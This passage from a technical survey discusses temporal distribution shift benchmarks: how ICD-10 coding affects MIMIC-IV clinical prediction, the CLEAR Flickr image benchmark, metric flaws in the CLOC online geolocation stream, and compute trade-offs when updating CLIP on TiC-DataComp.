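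Medical practice changed in ways that can alter the labels. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, trained models on MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The standard definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order antibiotics and microbiology samples. Over the four blocks, doctors took fewer samples early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. The same illness could therefore get a different label or a later onset time, which is concept drift. Clinicians told Yang and colleagues that the hospital's recent acquisitions and partnerships, which brought in different patients, may have changed the sampling.

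### A new code book in October 2015

On 1 October 2015, American hospitals switched from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10). The code for heart failure, for example, changed from 428 to I50. A model trained only on ICD-9 codes has no training examples of the new ones, even when the later patients are just like the earlier ones. *Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, spare clinical time series dataset* (2024) reports 209,359 admissions with ICD-9 codes and 122,317 with ICD-10 codes, so the change affects a large part of the database.

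Yang and colleagues tested the effect directly by training models on data from 2008–2010, using features similar to those in a commercial sepsis tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software. Nine of the features, such as diabetes and hypertension, relied on ICD codes. They then retrained the models without those nine. The table gives AUC in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
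|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, with ICD features | 72.9 | 72.3 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Recurrent network, without them | 71.6 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 67.1 |
| Logistic regression, with ICD features | 70.6 | 70.1 | 67.9 | 62.6 |
| Logistic regression, without them | 71.5 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 63.3 |

The recurrent network's score falls 20.4 points over the decade with the ICD features, ending close to chance, but only 4.5 points without them. The features add little, since a network trained on patients from all years scored 78.7 with them and 78.3 without. Logistic regression loses about 8 points either way, so the damage from the features depends on the model, and some of the decay has nothing to do with ICD codes.

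In Wild-Time, the codes are the only input. Yao and colleagues call them ICD-9 codes throughout and do not mention the switch to ICD-10. Most likely, the model receives the ICD-10 codes unchanged. Dropping the ICD-10 records would have left the 2017–2019 block almost empty, but it has 57,490 admissions. Conversion also seems unlikely, because the paper describes none and the instructions for building the dataset require four MIMIC-IV files, none of which is a conversion table. One sample record from the test period has ICD-9-style diagnosis codes, but it could date from the first 21 months of that period, before the switch.

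The scores fit this reading. ERM's average AUC is 72.9 over the two test blocks and 65.8 in the worse one, so the better block must average 80.0. Performance on this task falls with time, so the better block is probably 2014–2016, when 15 of the 36 months used ICD-10, and the worse one 2017–2019, when all of them did. Steady change in medicine could also produce this decline, but it less easily explains why the four incremental methods score between 50 and 53 in their worst block, about the same as guessing.

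Yao and colleagues repeated their experiments with 30% of each training block. On readmission, two methods that blend training examples, mixup and LISA, then both scored exactly 30.29% in their worst later block, with a standard deviation of 0.00 over three runs. Six separately trained networks can hardly produce such similar scores unless they all predicted the same label for every patient in the block, as one would expect if they had found no useful signal in the input. Always predicting the opposite label would have scored 69.7% in that block, about 10 points more than ERM's worst-block score with the full training data. Accuracy on readmission may therefore depend heavily on which label a model defaults to when it finds no such signal.

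The control that trains on all years cannot separate the effect of ICD-10 coding from the effect of newer patients, because its training data include both. A better test would translate all records into one coding system and repeat the time split. Two papers already translate the codes for other purposes. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) maps ICD-9 to ICD-10, and Ramadan and colleagues map ICD-10 to ICD-9. The high AUC that Ramadan and colleagues report doesn't show that translation removes the drift, because they split the admissions by MIMIC-IV's shifted dates, which do not put different patients in their true order.

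If the code book does explain most of the mortality drop, including this task is inconsistent with leaving the drug-binding dataset out of the suite because of its sudden drop. A new code book that takes effect on a single day is also a sudden shift, and nothing in the records from 2008 to 2013 would let a model extrapolate to it.

### Nine points of difference between runs

On the mortality task, ERM's scores vary little between runs for patients from the training years but widely for later patients. The standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points for the ID score, 9.0 for the average score on later blocks and 12.3 for the worst-block score. Unfamiliar codes may be the reason here too, since a network's output for a code absent from its training data depends largely on its random starting weights.

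ERM's scores have a standard deviation of 9.0 over three runs, so its average has a standard error of about 5.2 points. The best of the eleven methods on this task scores 78.0, which is 5.1 points above ERM and no more than that standard error. The ranking of the top methods is therefore very unreliable. If another method varied as much as ERM, it would take about 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

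### Guo and colleagues' test across year groups

Guo and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on MIMIC-IV, with 20 networks for each combination of task and method. They chose one intensive care stay per patient at random, so no patient could appear in both training and test data. Four hours into the stay, the model predicted four outcomes:

- death in hospital within 7 days
- a stay of more than 3 further days in intensive care
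- the start of invasive ventilation within 24 hours
- sepsis within 7 days

The inputs included laboratory results, prescriptions, bedside measurements and demographics. The models also used diagnosis and procedure codes, but only from before the current stay, which avoids the leakage that Ramadan and colleagues describe.

Guo and colleagues trained ERM on data from 2008–2010 and, for comparison, on data from 2017–2019, then tested both versions on the same set of test patients from 2017–2019. Training on the older data reduced AUC most for sepsis, by 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 10.1). The loss was also clear for long stays, but smaller for death and ventilation. Wild-Time's 18-point drop on mortality therefore looks unusual even for the same hospital in the same years. The outcomes and patients differ somewhat between the two studies, but a likely reason for the gap is that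 Guo and colleagues' models could also use measurements such as heart rate, whose meaning doesn't depend on the code book.

They then trained five domain generalization methods on 2008–2016, with each year group as a domain:

- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features from which the same classifier is best in every group.
- CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across groups.
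- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalizes differences between the groups' distributions of predictions.
- Adversarial learning trains the features so that a second network cannot tell which group a patient came from.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the group with the largest error.

CORAL, MMD and adversarial learning can match distributions without outcome labels, so Guo and colleagues also used them for unsupervised domain adaptation, using between 100 and 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

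None of the methods was reliably better than ERM trained on the same years, though some scored significantly higher or lower on particular tasks. The differences in AUC ranged from −0.3 to 5.0 points, and since Guo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed, the larger figure is presumably a loss compared with ERM. The number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference. When Guo and colleagues tuned the methods on patients from 2014–2016, the best settings tended to leave ordinary training almost unchanged.

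More recent labelled data helped. ERM trained on 2008–2016 scored up to 4.9 points higher on the last block than ERM trained on 2008–2010, but still up to 7.1 points lower than ERM trained on the last block itself. Guo and colleagues restated the sepsis results for a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, where the model raises an alarm when its predicted risk exceeds 10%.

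| Training data and method | Test years | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, ERM | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 plus unlabelled patients, adversarial learning | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019, ERM | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Retraining on data through 2016 avoids two missed cases and three false alarms, and adversarial learning avoids one more false alarm. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching distributions failed when the outcome rate or the relation between features and outcome had changed. Invariance across past years also doesn't protect a model when a hospital stops using a code that was reliable in all of those years.

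### Later clinical studies

A follow-up, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, instead uses networks that first learn from large numbers of unlabelled patient records and then adapt to each prediction task. To illustrate the stakes, it cites the sepsis model that Epic developed on data from 2013 to 2015. At Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, the model performed worse than expected and raised many false alarms. That failure cannot be attributed to time alone, because the later data also came from a different hospital.

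*Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, which proposes its own invariant learning method, also describes pretrained models as more robust over time. It cites a study in which domain generalization helped predict the readmission of diabetic patients across hospitals and populations. Neither result contradicts Guo and colleagues, who found no benefit from domain generalization across years. The diabetes study concerned spatial shift, and the gains from pretraining come from learning on many more records, not from making the year groups look alike.

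## CLEAR: ten years of Flickr photographs

CLEAR (Continual LEArning on Real-World Imagery) tests image classifiers on gradual changes in the look of things such as computers, cameras and dresses, using photographs uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014. A classifier trained on the first labelled period falls from 90% accuracy on that period to 82% on the last. In a 2025 evaluation, however, training on the first half of the same data led to no decline across the second half.

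### Permuted digits and other artificial changes

Lin and colleagues built CLEAR for research on continual learning, where most benchmarks used changes that researchers had designed. Permuted MNIST creates each new task by rearranging the pixels of handwritten digit images in a new random order, which is the same for every image in the task. Split-CIFAR divides the classes of a standard image dataset into groups that a model learns one after another. For CORe50, researchers recorded new examples of familiar objects under different lighting and against different backgrounds.

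Lin and colleagues object that such jumps are unnatural and may make the problem harder than necessary. Learning one arrangement of pixels doesn't help a model with the next, so researchers can't use these tests to study how past data help with future data. GDumb, a crude method that stores some examples and trains a new model from scratch at each new task, also does quite well on these tests.

### From 7.8 million photographs to 33,000

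The photographs come from YFCC100M, an archive of about 100 million Flickr images and videos. Lin and colleagues downloaded 7.85 million of the images, which are effectively a random sample because the archive's file list is already shuffled. They sorted the images by upload date and split them into 11 buckets of about 714,000 each.

Because the buckets are equal in size, they cover unequal stretches of time. Bucket 0 runs from January 2004 to April 2007, when Flickr had fewer uploads, and the others cover seven to eleven months each. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), which uses CLEAR to test continual learning methods, describes its ten CLEAR tasks as one per year, but each covers less than a year. The original dataset labels only buckets 1 to 10, so the labelled photographs cover seven years rather than ten.

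The upload date can also be much later than the date of the photograph. Old holiday pictures posted in 2013, for example, are in a late bucket, so the buckets probably differ less than their dates suggest.

Lin and colleagues chose ten classes that they expected to change: computer, camera, bus, sweater, dress, racing, hockey, cosplay, baseball and soccer. For example, cameras moved into phones, and cosplayers tend to dress as fictional characters who are popular that year. Accuracy probably falls more over time with these classes than it would with classes such as trees or dogs.

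They then collected photographs for each class, one bucket at a time:

1. They wrote a short text query, such as "laptop" for the computer class.
2. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, to turn the query and every photograph into lists of 1,024 numbers. The more closely a photograph's list matches the query's, the higher its score.
3. They took the 600 photographs with the highest scores and replaced any that also ranked high for another class.
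4. They asked three crowd workers what each photograph showed, and kept it only if at least two agreed on a single class. About 20% of CLIP's choices were wrong.
5. They drew 300 photographs at random from those that remained.

An eleventh class, "background", contains photographs that scored low on the queries. That makes 3,300 labelled photographs per bucket and 33,000 in total.

Every class has the same number of photographs in every bucket, so label shift cannot lower accuracy. Concept drift should also be small, because the crowd workers judged old and new photographs by the same instructions. CLEAR therefore mostly measures covariate shift.

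### Testing on the next bucket

Lin and colleagues test models in two ways. One is the iid ("independent and identically distributed") protocol, in which training and test examples come from the same distribution. They randomly split each bucket into 2,310 training and 990 test photographs. They then train a model on one bucket after another and score it on every test set after each step, which gives a complete accuracy matrix.

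In the streaming protocol, the model trains on all 3,300 photographs in one bucket and is tested on all 3,300 in the next, which then become training data. The score is next-domain accuracy.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains each new model to predict the correct labels and to reproduce the old model's outputs. Experience replay mixes stored photographs from earlier buckets into the training data. ResNet-18 is a small image network, trained here from scratch. The table's "linear" rows give results for training only a final layer on features from a pretrained network.

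| Network and method | Same bucket, iid | Next bucket, iid | Next bucket, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-18, experience replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-18, GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| Linear, LwF | 91.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| Linear, experience replay | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Linear, GDumb | 85.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

Under the iid protocol, ResNet-18 with LwF loses 2.1 points between the current bucket and the next. Little of this loss can come from harder test photographs, because the two averages use almost the same test sets. But some of it may be unrelated to time. As with portraits from the same yearbook, a random split can put photographs of one baseball game in both the training and test sets, which makes the same-bucket test easier.

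Under the streaming protocol, the same method scores 78.8% on the next bucket, higher than its same-bucket score under the iid protocol. The streaming model trains on 100% of each bucket instead of 70%, or 43% more photographs, so its higher score doesn't show that the loss has gone away. Comparing the two next-bucket columns shows that the extra data add 3.1 points for ResNet-18 with LwF but only 0.5 for the linear layer, which needs fewer labels.

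Lin and colleagues say that the streaming protocol partly addresses the drop on the next bucket. The protocol raises the score only because it adds labels, which would help just as much if nothing changed over time. It also leaves no held-out photographs from the current bucket, so nobody can calculate the ratio of old to up-to-date accuracy that Iovine and colleagues use to separate drift from difficulty.

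Lin and colleagues take GDumb's low scores as a sign that CLEAR changes smoothly, since GDumb throws away what earlier models learned. This is weak evidence, because a network trained from scratch on only 3,300 photographs would also do badly if all the buckets were alike.

### Features from the oldest photographs

Bucket 0 has no labels in the original dataset, but Lin and colleagues used it to pretrain a ResNet-50, a larger network, with MoCo V2, which needs no labels. The network learns to recognize two altered copies of a photograph as the same picture and to tell them apart from other pictures. They then froze the network and trained a linear layer on its features to predict the 11 classes.

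The best next-domain accuracy under the streaming protocol rose from 78.8% to 91.4%. Bucket 0 ends before the first labelled photograph, so the features contain no information from the test years. The encoders in the HuffPost task may contain information from that task's test years.

The 12.6-point gain comes from both pretraining and a larger network. ResNet-50 has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18, and it was pretrained on some 714,000 additional photographs, more than 200 times the number of labelled ones in a bucket. Lin and colleagues report no results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, which would help separate the effects of size and pretraining.

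Drift does not seem to be the main reason for the small network's low accuracy. When Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 70% of the labelled photographs from all ten buckets at once, it scored only 81.1% on the remaining 30%. That is about 3 points above LwF's same-bucket accuracy and far below the linear layer's.

### Newer labels and more labels

Lin and colleagues also trained linear layers on features from four other networks. Their results can be used to separate the benefit of newer labels from the benefit of more labels. The table gives next-domain accuracy under the streaming protocol for a linear layer trained from scratch on three sets of labels. BYOL is another method of learning features without labels, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

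| Source of the features | Labels from the first bucket | Labels from the latest bucket | Labels from all buckets so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo on Flickr, bucket 0 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| MoCo on ImageNet | 88.8 | 90.1 | 92.7 |
| BYOL on ImageNet | 91.4 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| ImageNet with labels | 93.6 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| CLIP | 80.1 | 80.4 | 83.5 |

The classifiers in the first two columns of scores each train on 3,300 photographs and are tested on the same buckets, so the difference between their scores, 0.3 to 2.2 points, is the average gain from newer labels. Adding the labels from all earlier buckets raises scores by another 1.1 to 3.1 points. Having more labels helps more than having newer ones for every network except the one trained on bucket 0.

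Lin and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet features work better than the Flickr ones because ImageNet contains photographs from the same years as CLEAR. That may be part of the reason, but ImageNet is also larger and more carefully chosen. CLIP's last place is odd, since CLIP was used to select the photographs. Lin and colleagues believe that its features transfer poorly to other tasks, though the training settings may not have suited those features.

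The iid results help to explain the fall from 90% to 82% with the Flickr features. A classifier trained only on the first bucket averages 86.7% over all ten test sets. Testing each bucket with a classifier trained on its own photographs, using the same number of labels, raises the average to 89.1%. This is close to the 90% that the first-bucket classifier scores on its own bucket, so the later photographs can't be much harder on average, and most of the average fall comes from the age of the labels.

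### Which old photographs to keep

Many continual learning methods keep a replay buffer, a small store of past examples to train on again. They usually fill it by reservoir sampling. Once the buffer is full with k photographs, the i-th photograph enters with probability k/i and replaces a random old one. Every photograph seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer.

Lin and colleagues multiply this probability by a factor α:

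p = α · k/i

With α = 1, this is ordinary reservoir sampling. A larger α favours recent photographs, and with α = i/k every new photograph enters the buffer, so it holds only the latest k. The table gives next-domain accuracy under the streaming protocol for the two kinds of buffer, each with room for one bucket.

| Model | Uniform buffer | Buffer favouring recent photographs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
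| Linear layer, trained from scratch for each bucket | 87.6 | 88.9 | 1.3 |
| Linear layer, updated from the previous one | 89.5 | 91.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-18, updated from the previous one | 71.6 | 77.2 | 5.6 |

Only the first row isolates the effect of recency, because both classifiers there train on the same number of photographs. The updated models also benefit from training on a larger number of distinct photographs. By the ninth bucket, a uniform buffer contains only about 370 of that bucket's 3,300 photographs, and the model never trains on most of the others. A buffer that always takes in the whole new bucket lets the model train on every photograph at some point. This probably explains why the gain is so large for ResNet-18, which has to learn its features from the labelled photographs alone.

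If the classifier starts from scratch each time, favouring recent photographs lowers its average accuracy on earlier buckets from 88.9% to 88.0% under the iid protocol. If it starts from the previous classifier instead, favouring recent photographs raises accuracy on earlier buckets from 90.6% to 91.7%. A linear layer that is updated this way and stores only the latest bucket reaches 91.1% on the next one, the same as a layer that stores every photograph.

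### CLEAR-100 and the 2022 challenge

Lin and colleagues later added CLEAR-100, a version with 100 classes, such as violins and vending machines. It draws on about 40 million Flickr images and has labels in all 11 buckets, with roughly 10,000 training and 5,000 test photographs in each. The original dataset is now called CLEAR-10.

The organizers' slides for the CVPR 2022 VPLOW Workshop report results for a ResNet-18 on CLEAR-100. Trained on bucket 1, it scores 42.0% on that bucket, 39.4% on the next and 36.6% on the tenth. A network trained on all ten buckets scores 67.2% on the tenth. Most of this 30.6-point difference probably comes from having ten times as many labels. The first network scores only 42.0% even on its own bucket, so training on an equally small set of labels from the tenth bucket would probably not do much better there.

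The same workshop hosted a competition on both versions, run through AIcrowd. Each team submitted ten models, one for each training bucket, and the organizers tested every model on ten held-out sets. The rules banned pretrained networks and additional labelled data. According to CLEAR Benchmark's *1st CLEAR Challenge (CVPR'22)*, the organizers' summary, 79 people took part. Teams could store as many old photographs as they liked but could train for no more than 12 hours per bucket on one graphics card.

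On the CLEAR-10 leaderboard at AIcrowd, the organizers' ResNet-18 has a next-domain accuracy of 64.9%, and the top entry has 90.1%. The code page of the winning team, Tencent Youtu Research's *VPLOW_CLEAR22*, lists 92.5% on CLEAR-10 and 91.3% on CLEAR-100. The leading teams reused old photographs in training, used larger networks, and altered or blended training images. Some also used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly.

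Without a pretrained network, the winners did about as well on CLEAR-10 as Lin and colleagues' linear layer, although the test photographs were different. ResNet-18 trained in the standard way was a weak baseline, and better training can apparently make up most of the 12.6 points gained from unsupervised pretraining.

The winning CLEAR-10 models score 93.4% on the current bucket and 92.5% on the next, a difference of only 0.9 points. Their large improvement over the baseline came mainly from classifying photographs better in every period. The organizers nevertheless concluded that generalization to later buckets is the bottleneck in continual learning.

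Researchers still use both versions. *DuoCL* (2026) proposes a continual learning method and tests it on CLEAR-10, CLEAR-100 and eight other image datasets, including CLOC, a much larger stream from the same Flickr archive.

### No decline across five later buckets

In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues trained on the first five labelled buckets and tested on the last five. They were testing a method that uses the dates, but they also report scores for ERM. They used a ResNet-18 for CLEAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for CLEAR-100, and they mention no pretraining for either.

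| Dataset | Next bucket | Average of five later buckets | Worst later bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-10 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 62.6 |

On CLEAR-10, accuracy is lowest on the bucket directly after training, and the four buckets after that average 81.3%. On CLEAR-100, the four later buckets average about 63.0%, which is 0.9 points lower than the bucket directly after training.

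Chance could hide a small decline, because an accuracy of 81% on 3,000 test photographs has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The CLEAR-10 scores for single buckets also appear to come from single training runs, since each corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 3,000. But the classifier that fell from 90% to 82% lost almost a point per bucket. At that rate, accuracy on the last four buckets would average about 2 points lower than on the next one, and chance is unlikely to turn such a loss into a small gain.

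Accuracy could also have dropped immediately after the cut without declining further with distance. Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy on held-out photographs from the training buckets, so their figures would not show such a drop. Lin and colleagues' ResNet-18 models lost about 2 points in a single step from one bucket to the next.

The two experiments also differ in ways that would make ERM's accuracy steadier. ERM trains on almost four years of photographs, from April 2007 to February 2011, while the first-bucket classifier trains on less than one. ERM's training data therefore include more designs of each product, and its last test bucket is only five steps away instead of nine. ERM also learns its features from those four years, while the first-bucket classifier uses features learned from photographs from before April 2007, and those features may also go out of date. One could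 check these explanations by training the same network on one bucket and on five, with the same total number of photographs.

The way Lin and colleagues selected photographs may have reduced all of these losses. For each class, they took only the photographs in a bucket that CLIP matched most closely to the query, fewer than one in a thousand. The best matches for "laptop" are probably clear pictures of typical laptops. Bulky desktops from 2007 and tablets from 2013 would rank lower, even though the move from desktops to laptops and tablets was one of the largest changes in the class. The crowd workers would have accepted both as computers, but they only saw what CLIP had retrieved. They also removed photographs they could not agree on, which may have included unusual designs.

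Lin and colleagues selected the photographs in every bucket with the same model and query, which would make the buckets more alike than random samples of Flickr from the same periods. This may explain why the losses on CLEAR are modest, but not why only one of the two classifiers declined, since both used photographs selected this way. To measure the effect, researchers could have people label a random sample of photographs from each bucket and test the existing classifiers on them. This would be expensive because most Flickr photographs show none of the ten classes.

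## CLOC and TiC-DataComp: streams of millions of images

CLEAR has only 33,000 labelled photographs because people had to check each one. Other images don't need manual labelling, because cameras and phones often record a photograph's location and many web pages attach a short description to an image. CLOC (Continual LOCalization) is a stream of 39 million photographs with locations, and TiC-DataComp has 12.7 billion images with captions. When labelled data keep arriving on this scale, a model can be updated with new data, and the problem is to keep it current with as little computation as possible.

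### Guess the place, then learn the answer

Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021) introduced CLOC in *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts*. They took the photographs from the same Flickr archive as CLEAR and divided the map into 712 cells, and the model has to predict which cell each photograph comes from. The stream contains 39 million photographs. Cai and colleagues used another 2 million for preprocessing and held out 392,000 to test how much the model retains.

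The model goes through the stream once, in order of time:

1. It predicts the cell for each photograph in the next small batch.
2. Those predictions count towards its score.
3. It receives the correct cells and trains on the batch, usually together with some stored older photographs.
4. It moves on to the next batch.

CLEAR's streaming protocol works the same way, but in steps of 3,300 photographs. The score on CLOC is online accuracy, the share of correct predictions so far. If f_{i−1} is the model just before it learns the label of photograph i, then after t photographs

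online accuracy = (number of i ≤ t for which f_{i−1}(x_i) = y_i) / t.

The stream covers 2006 to 2014 and averages about 12,000 photographs a day, so a batch of 64 spans roughly eight minutes. Online accuracy therefore tests a model on photographs uploaded minutes after its training data, whereas Wild-Time uses photographs taken years later. Cai and colleagues checked that the stream also changes over longer periods, using a model trained only on photographs from 2010.

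### Learning rate, batch size and replay

Cai and colleagues used CLOC to study three training choices that work differently in a stream.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Researchers usually lower it towards zero as training nears its planned end, but a stream has no planned end, and a model with a rate near zero could hardly learn anything new. Cai and colleagues' method, PoLRS, adjusts the rate during the stream by training copies of the model at different rates and continuing with the one that does best on the newest photographs.

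They also compared batch sizes from 64 to 256 and found that larger batches lowered accuracy, although much larger batches work in ordinary training. In a single pass through the data, a model trained with batches of 256 is updated only a quarter as often as one trained with batches of 64.

They tried replay buffers of 40,000, 4 million and all 39 million photographs. A larger buffer helps preserve older knowledge but gives the newest photographs a smaller share of the training. Their second method, ADRep, adjusts the buffer size during training.

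### Scoring well without looking at the photograph

People tend to upload several photographs from the same place in a row, so the next label is often the same as the last one. Suppose ten photographs arrive from these cities:

Paris, Paris, Paris, Rome, Rome, Rome, Rome, Oslo, Oslo, Paris

A program that ignores the images and always repeats the previous label gets six of the last nine labels right. It is wrong only when the city changes.

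Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested a "blind classifier" that guesses the most common label among the last few photographs. On CLOC, it scored 17% using the last ten labels. They give the chance level as 2%, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common cell, since a random choice among the 712 cells would be right only 0.14% of the time. On Continual Google Landmarks, a stream of 460,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, repeating the last label was right half the time.

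Cai and colleagues had used a blind classifier, so the weakness was already known. Hammoud and colleagues showed that neural networks can exploit it too. Their deliberately bad method, OverAdapt, freezes a pretrained network and trains only the final layer, always on the newest photographs. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two networks trained in full. "Next" is online accuracy, and "past" is the final model's accuracy on held-out photographs from the whole stream.

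| What the model trains on | CLOC, next | CLOC, past | Landmarks, next | Landmarks, past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest photographs, final layer only (OverAdapt) | 27 | 1 | 82 | 5 |
| Newest photographs, whole network | 24 | 1 | 78 | 7 |
| Random photographs from the whole past, whole network | 14 | 18 | 34 | 42 |

OverAdapt easily beats the other methods on the next photographs in the stream, but by the end it recognizes almost nothing from the stream as a whole. A model that had learned what the Eiffel Tower looks like should still recognize it in last year's photographs.

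### Testing about a day ahead

Hammoud and colleagues fix this by skipping S photographs before testing. After learning from photograph t, the model predicts the label of photograph t + 1 + S instead of t + 1. In the invented sequence, with S = 3, the program that repeats labels must predict four places ahead, and all six of its predictions are wrong.

They chose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, to keep real change in between as small as possible. S was 256 photographs for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC, which is a little over a day of uploads at the average rate. They call the resulting score near-future accuracy.

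On the landmarks, the two models trained on the newest photographs then lose about 70 points and fall behind the models trained on random past photographs, whose scores stay about the same. The best method on CLOC reaches a near-future accuracy of 16% when allowed five updates per batch, slightly below the blind classifier's score on the original test.

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that remembering old data is the key to adapting to new data, but one of their own results on CLOC complicates this. The sampling strategy with the best near-future accuracy took half of each batch from the newest photographs and half from the whole past, although the resulting model remembered much less than one trained on random past photographs. Recent photographs therefore seem to have some value on CLOC beyond repeated labels, as one would expect if the stream drifts.

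They also acknowledge that they removed only the repetition in labels. Photographs taken a day apart may still look alike, for example because of the weather. Online accuracy still has some meaning, because repeated locations are a real feature of Flickr and someone who only wants to place the next upload should use them. But a high score is poor evidence that a model has kept up with changes in how places look.

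Online accuracy also doesn't measure how long each update takes. When *Real Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) accounted for the computation each method required, none of the continual learning methods it tested could compete with a simple baseline.

### Putting dates on 12.7 billion images

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) designed their benchmark around the amount of computation required. They trained CLIP models, which learn from captions and need no human labels, so a new web crawl can be used for training immediately.

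Garg and colleagues started from DataComp, a public collection of image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, an organization that has released snapshots of the web roughly every month for years. DataComp has no dates, so they found the earliest snapshot that contained each pair and used its month as the date. About 100 million pairs were no longer available, which left 12.7 billion from 2014 to 2022. They merged the small early years into 2016, which gives seven yearly training sets.

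Each pair's date records when the crawler first found it, which may be years after someone posted it. Garg and colleagues compared the crawl dates of 10,000 Flickr images with their true upload dates and found a clear correlation. But they checked only one website, and a correlation doesn't rule out long delays.

The way the crawler collected pages also changed. The number of pairs jumps from 666 million in 2016 to 1.9 billion in 2017. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found similar jumps in web text and traced them to Common Crawl's 2017 expansion, which added pages within two links of a million popular websites. A model trained on data through 2016 may therefore do worse on 2017 data partly because the crawler visited different sites, even if the sites had not changed.

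The filter used to remove bad data can favour certain years. A basic filter, which keeps English captions of reasonable length and images of reasonable size, leaves about 2.9 billion pairs. A stricter filter uses existing CLIP models to select pairs, and it keeps a larger share of the old data than of the new. In the largest experiments, models trained on the stricter filter's selection did 6% better on standard benchmarks but over 5% worse on the time-stamped tests. Choosing a filter by standard benchmarks alone would therefore have made models worse on recent data.

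Garg and colleagues made two kinds of dated test and removed the test pairs from the training data:

- For retrieval, they draw 4,000 pairs from one year. The model has to find the right caption for each image among the 4,000, or the right image for each caption.
- For classification, they look for captions that mention exactly one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, and keep those whose meaning is close enough to the definition of the class. They did not use CLIP for this selection, since it might have favoured images that CLIP already handles well.

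### What an older CLIP misses

OpenAI trained its original CLIP models on data up to 2020. On retrieval with image-text pairs from 2021 and 2022, they score about 8% lower than models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, that were trained on data up to 2022. The two groups perform about equally well on standard benchmarks.

Both groups were tested on the same pairs, so harder pairs cannot explain the gap. The newer models have another advantage, because their training data came from Common Crawl, as the test pairs did. But that should help them in every test year, and only the OpenAI models do much worse on 2021–2022 than on 2014–2016. Garg and colleagues also trained new models without any of the test pairs and found the same pattern. The age of the training data is therefore the most likely cause.

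The loss is concentrated in a few subjects. It is larger for captions that mention COVID-19, which barely existed as a topic when OpenAI collected its data. For images from Flickr, there is little sign of a loss. Averaged over all ImageNet classes, the loss is only about 1%, but it is larger for motor vehicles. (The main text gives about 4% for vehicles and the appendix about 7%.)

The small loss on Flickr images is consistent with the modest losses on CLEAR. It also means the 8% figure depends on the mix of subjects in the test, much as the loss on satellite images depends on the share of images from Africa.

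### Where the fourfold saving comes from

The usual way to update a CLIP model is to train a new one from scratch on all the data so far. Garg and colleagues compared this method, which they call the Oracle, with continuing to train last year's model while replaying old data.

Suppose each yearly update has a computing budget C. The Oracle gets C in the first year, 2C in the second and so on, because it has more data to learn from each time. Over T years, the two approaches cost

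retraining: C + 2C + … + TC = C · T(T + 1)/2

continuing: C + C + … + C = C · T

Retraining from scratch at every step takes (T + 1)/2 times as much compute as continuing from the previous model, where T is the number of steps. That is 4 times as much for TiC-DataComp, which has seven steps, and 2.5 times as much for two smaller benchmarks that Garg and colleagues built from Flickr and Reddit, which have four steps each. The saving follows from the budget rule and would grow with more updates. The experiments test how much accuracy is lost by continuing instead of retraining.

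The table gives results in percent for the large version of TiC-DataComp. "Earlier", "same" and "later" are retrieval scores on data from before, during and after each model's last training year, averaged over the seven models.

| Method | Relative compute | ImageNet | Earlier | Same | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, new data only | 1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Continue, replay a limited sample | 1 | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
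| Continue, replay everything | 1 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| The same, with extra compute | 1.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Retrain from scratch | 4 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Garg and colleagues describe full replay as within 1% of retraining on the dated tests, but on this version the gaps are between 0.6 and 2.2 points. On ImageNet, the gap is 4.7 points. Continued training with 50% more compute nearly closes this gap, and retraining still takes 2.7 times as much compute as continuing.

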